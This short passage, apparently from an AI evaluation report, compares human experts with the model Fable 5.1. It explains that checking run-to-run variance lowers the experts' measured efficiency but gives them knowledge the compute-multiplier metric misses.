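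The strongest experts showed more wisdom than Fable 5.1 because they measured the random variation between runs. Such checks use up the budget, so an expert who would reach a certain score in 20 hours without them needs 24 if they take four hours, and looks a sixth less efficient. The expert saves some of that time later by not building on a lucky result, whose score is unlikely to recur on the hidden data. But the expert also learns how far to trust the result, which the compute multiplier doesn't measure.
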